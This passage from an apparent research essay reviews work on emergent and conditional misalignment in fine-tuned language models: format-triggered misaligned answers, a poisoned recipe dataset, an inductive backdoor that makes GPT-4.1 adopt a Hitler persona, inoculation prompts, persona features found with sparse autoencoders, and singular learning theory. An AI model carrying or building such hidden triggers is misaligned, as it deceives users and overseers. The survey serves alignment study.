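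These results are only indirect evidence about goals. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The training examples were also deliberately bad, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct.

### Behaviour that stays tied to a context

In the bit example, we should also expect that if the training data include harmless answers to ordinary questions, the constant no longer fits and the model has to make its behaviour depend on $c$. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found roughly this when they mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary requests in various proportions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told the model to format its answer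 as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and with the same instruction it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 43.3% and 31.2% under the formatting instruction.

An ordinary question in a coding format combines two cues that were associated with opposite behaviors in training, like a coin at the wrong end of a CoinRun level. Under the minimum-degree rule, the model would favor neither cue. In these tests, the models usually followed the ordinary topic, but the format had a large effect. The percentages don't directly measure the relative strength of the cues, because even GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers just 65% of the time in coding-like contexts.

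In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The learned rule applied in a narrow set of contexts but affected more than recipes, so a description of it has to cover both when it applies and what the model then does.

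Later training on good examples can leave such a dependence in place. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o looked almost normal, but its rate of misaligned answers was still about ten times higher with the coding format than without it, at 0.41%. Maze agents also kept early values that later training did not lower, and the hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. The effect in GPT-4o is much smaller, and the later training removed most of the original misalignment.

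Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. They put the test questions inside a message about preparing a class, similar to the training requests. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.3%. The teaching context in training had prevented broad misalignment in ordinary conversations, but in GPT-4.1 it had also become a trigger for it.

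They took another dataset from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. It contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that ask for the answer in a distinctive format. The answers to those 90 questions match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, one names Wagner as a favourite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset normally behaved well, but when a question asked for that format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

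A simplicity bias can explain this if we measure simplicity relative to what the model has already learned. Suppose memorising each of the 90 answers takes 10 bits, or 900 bits in all. A model that has already learned the biographies of a million people can pick out one of them with 20 bits and derive all the answers from that biography. For an untrained network, the description would have to include the biography itself, so memorising the answers would probably take fewer bits. These numbers are made up, and a real prediction would require measuring both description lengths before training.

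Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent the persona by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This kind of instruction, called an inoculation prompt, gives the model another explanation for the unusual answers. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction in the prompt, even when a question used the distinctive format, but they did so almost every time when it was included. More surprisingly, the persona also often appeared with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

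A bias towards low sensitivity would produce this kind of mistake, since the two instructions share several words and distinguishing them depends mostly on "never". But the bias doesn't predict which other prompts will act as triggers. Among models that differed only in their random seed, some never claimed to be Hitler when given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", and others did in up to 90% of their answers. A different inoculation prompt produced much more specific triggers.

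### Personas learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in the models' internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they suspected that the features that matter for generalisation form during pretraining.

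The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 that became most active after training on bad advice or insecure code, then artificially strengthened each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

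They suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training answers more likely. A malicious persona is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening it reduces the training error, but that persona also recommends robbing banks. The explanation also fits the control in which the user wants insecure code for a class, since a helpful assistant would write that code too.

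Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, and it became broadly misaligned even though the only feedback on each answer was a single number. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" or similar persona in their written reasoning.

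The persona explanation came after the discovery of emergent misalignment, but the feature does allow some predictions. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, though their tests found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only at about 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature can thus give an early warning, but only after someone has trained the model, and finding it required models already known to be misaligned.

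Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that salience and history determine what a model learns, because a model trained on many stories about villains can easily imitate one.

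Personas may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the most up-voted ones also caused some, which a villain persona explains poorly. The models may have partly lost their earlier safety training, as networks often lose old skills when they train on something new.

Zhang and colleagues also came closest to a forecast based on the original model. They used its internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards, and could account for 20 to 50% of the variation. The starting point therefore matters, even for individual questions. But they needed results from models already fine-tuned to fit the predictor, so this is not yet a prediction from a known bias.

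Some of the findings may be less robust than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because of differences in the length of the answers. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

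### From data to structure to behaviour

A broader theory would explain which features pretraining creates and how fine-tuning uses them. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that AI alignment requires such a theory. On their account, patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Most alignment methods change only the data, so they control the structure indirectly.

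Their most precise example comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. One such model is a tiny network that outputs $abx$ for an input $x$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. If the correct output is always 0, the network is right whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The best settings therefore form two crossing lines instead of the single point that classical statistics assumes. Large neural networks have the same property on a much greater scale.

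The theory's main formula has the same form as Elliott and colleagues' formula for agents, with error in place of regret. After $n$ examples, apart from smaller terms, the idealised learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average error at the best point in the region and $\lambda$ is again the local learning coefficient, which is low for simple solutions. The second term arises because the settings that remain likely are roughly those whose average error is within $1/n$ of the local minimum, and their volume shrinks approximately as $n^{-\lambda}$.

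Suppose the intended solution's $\lambda$ is 20 higher than a shortcut's, but its average error is 0.01 lower. Learning then favours the shortcut until $n/\log n$ reaches $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$, at about 20,000 examples. Training on too few examples can therefore produce a simpler behaviour than the intended one, even if the data uniquely specify the intended behaviour.

Real networks learn by gradient descent, so the theory applies to them only by analogy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence. In one experiment, transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$ and later moved towards a memorising solution with a higher one. Small language models also learn simple patterns, such as which token tends to follow another, before complex ones such as nested brackets. But these studies trained models from scratch.

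For a pretrained model, the smaller terms may matter more than the formula suggests. One could represent pretraining by giving the idealised learner starting probabilities concentrated around the pretrained weights. These probabilities add a constant to the comparison between rules, and the constant becomes negligible only when $n$ is large. Suppose the narrow and broad rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, but the narrow rule's $\lambda$ is lower by 2. With 6,000 examples, this multiplies the odds in its favour by $6{,}000^2$, or 36 million. If pretraining had made the broad rule $10^{17}$ times as likely as the narrow one, the broad rule would still be more likely after fine-tuning, and it would take over 300 million examples to reverse this. To predict the outcome, one would have to measure that starting advantage, which the formula leaves out.
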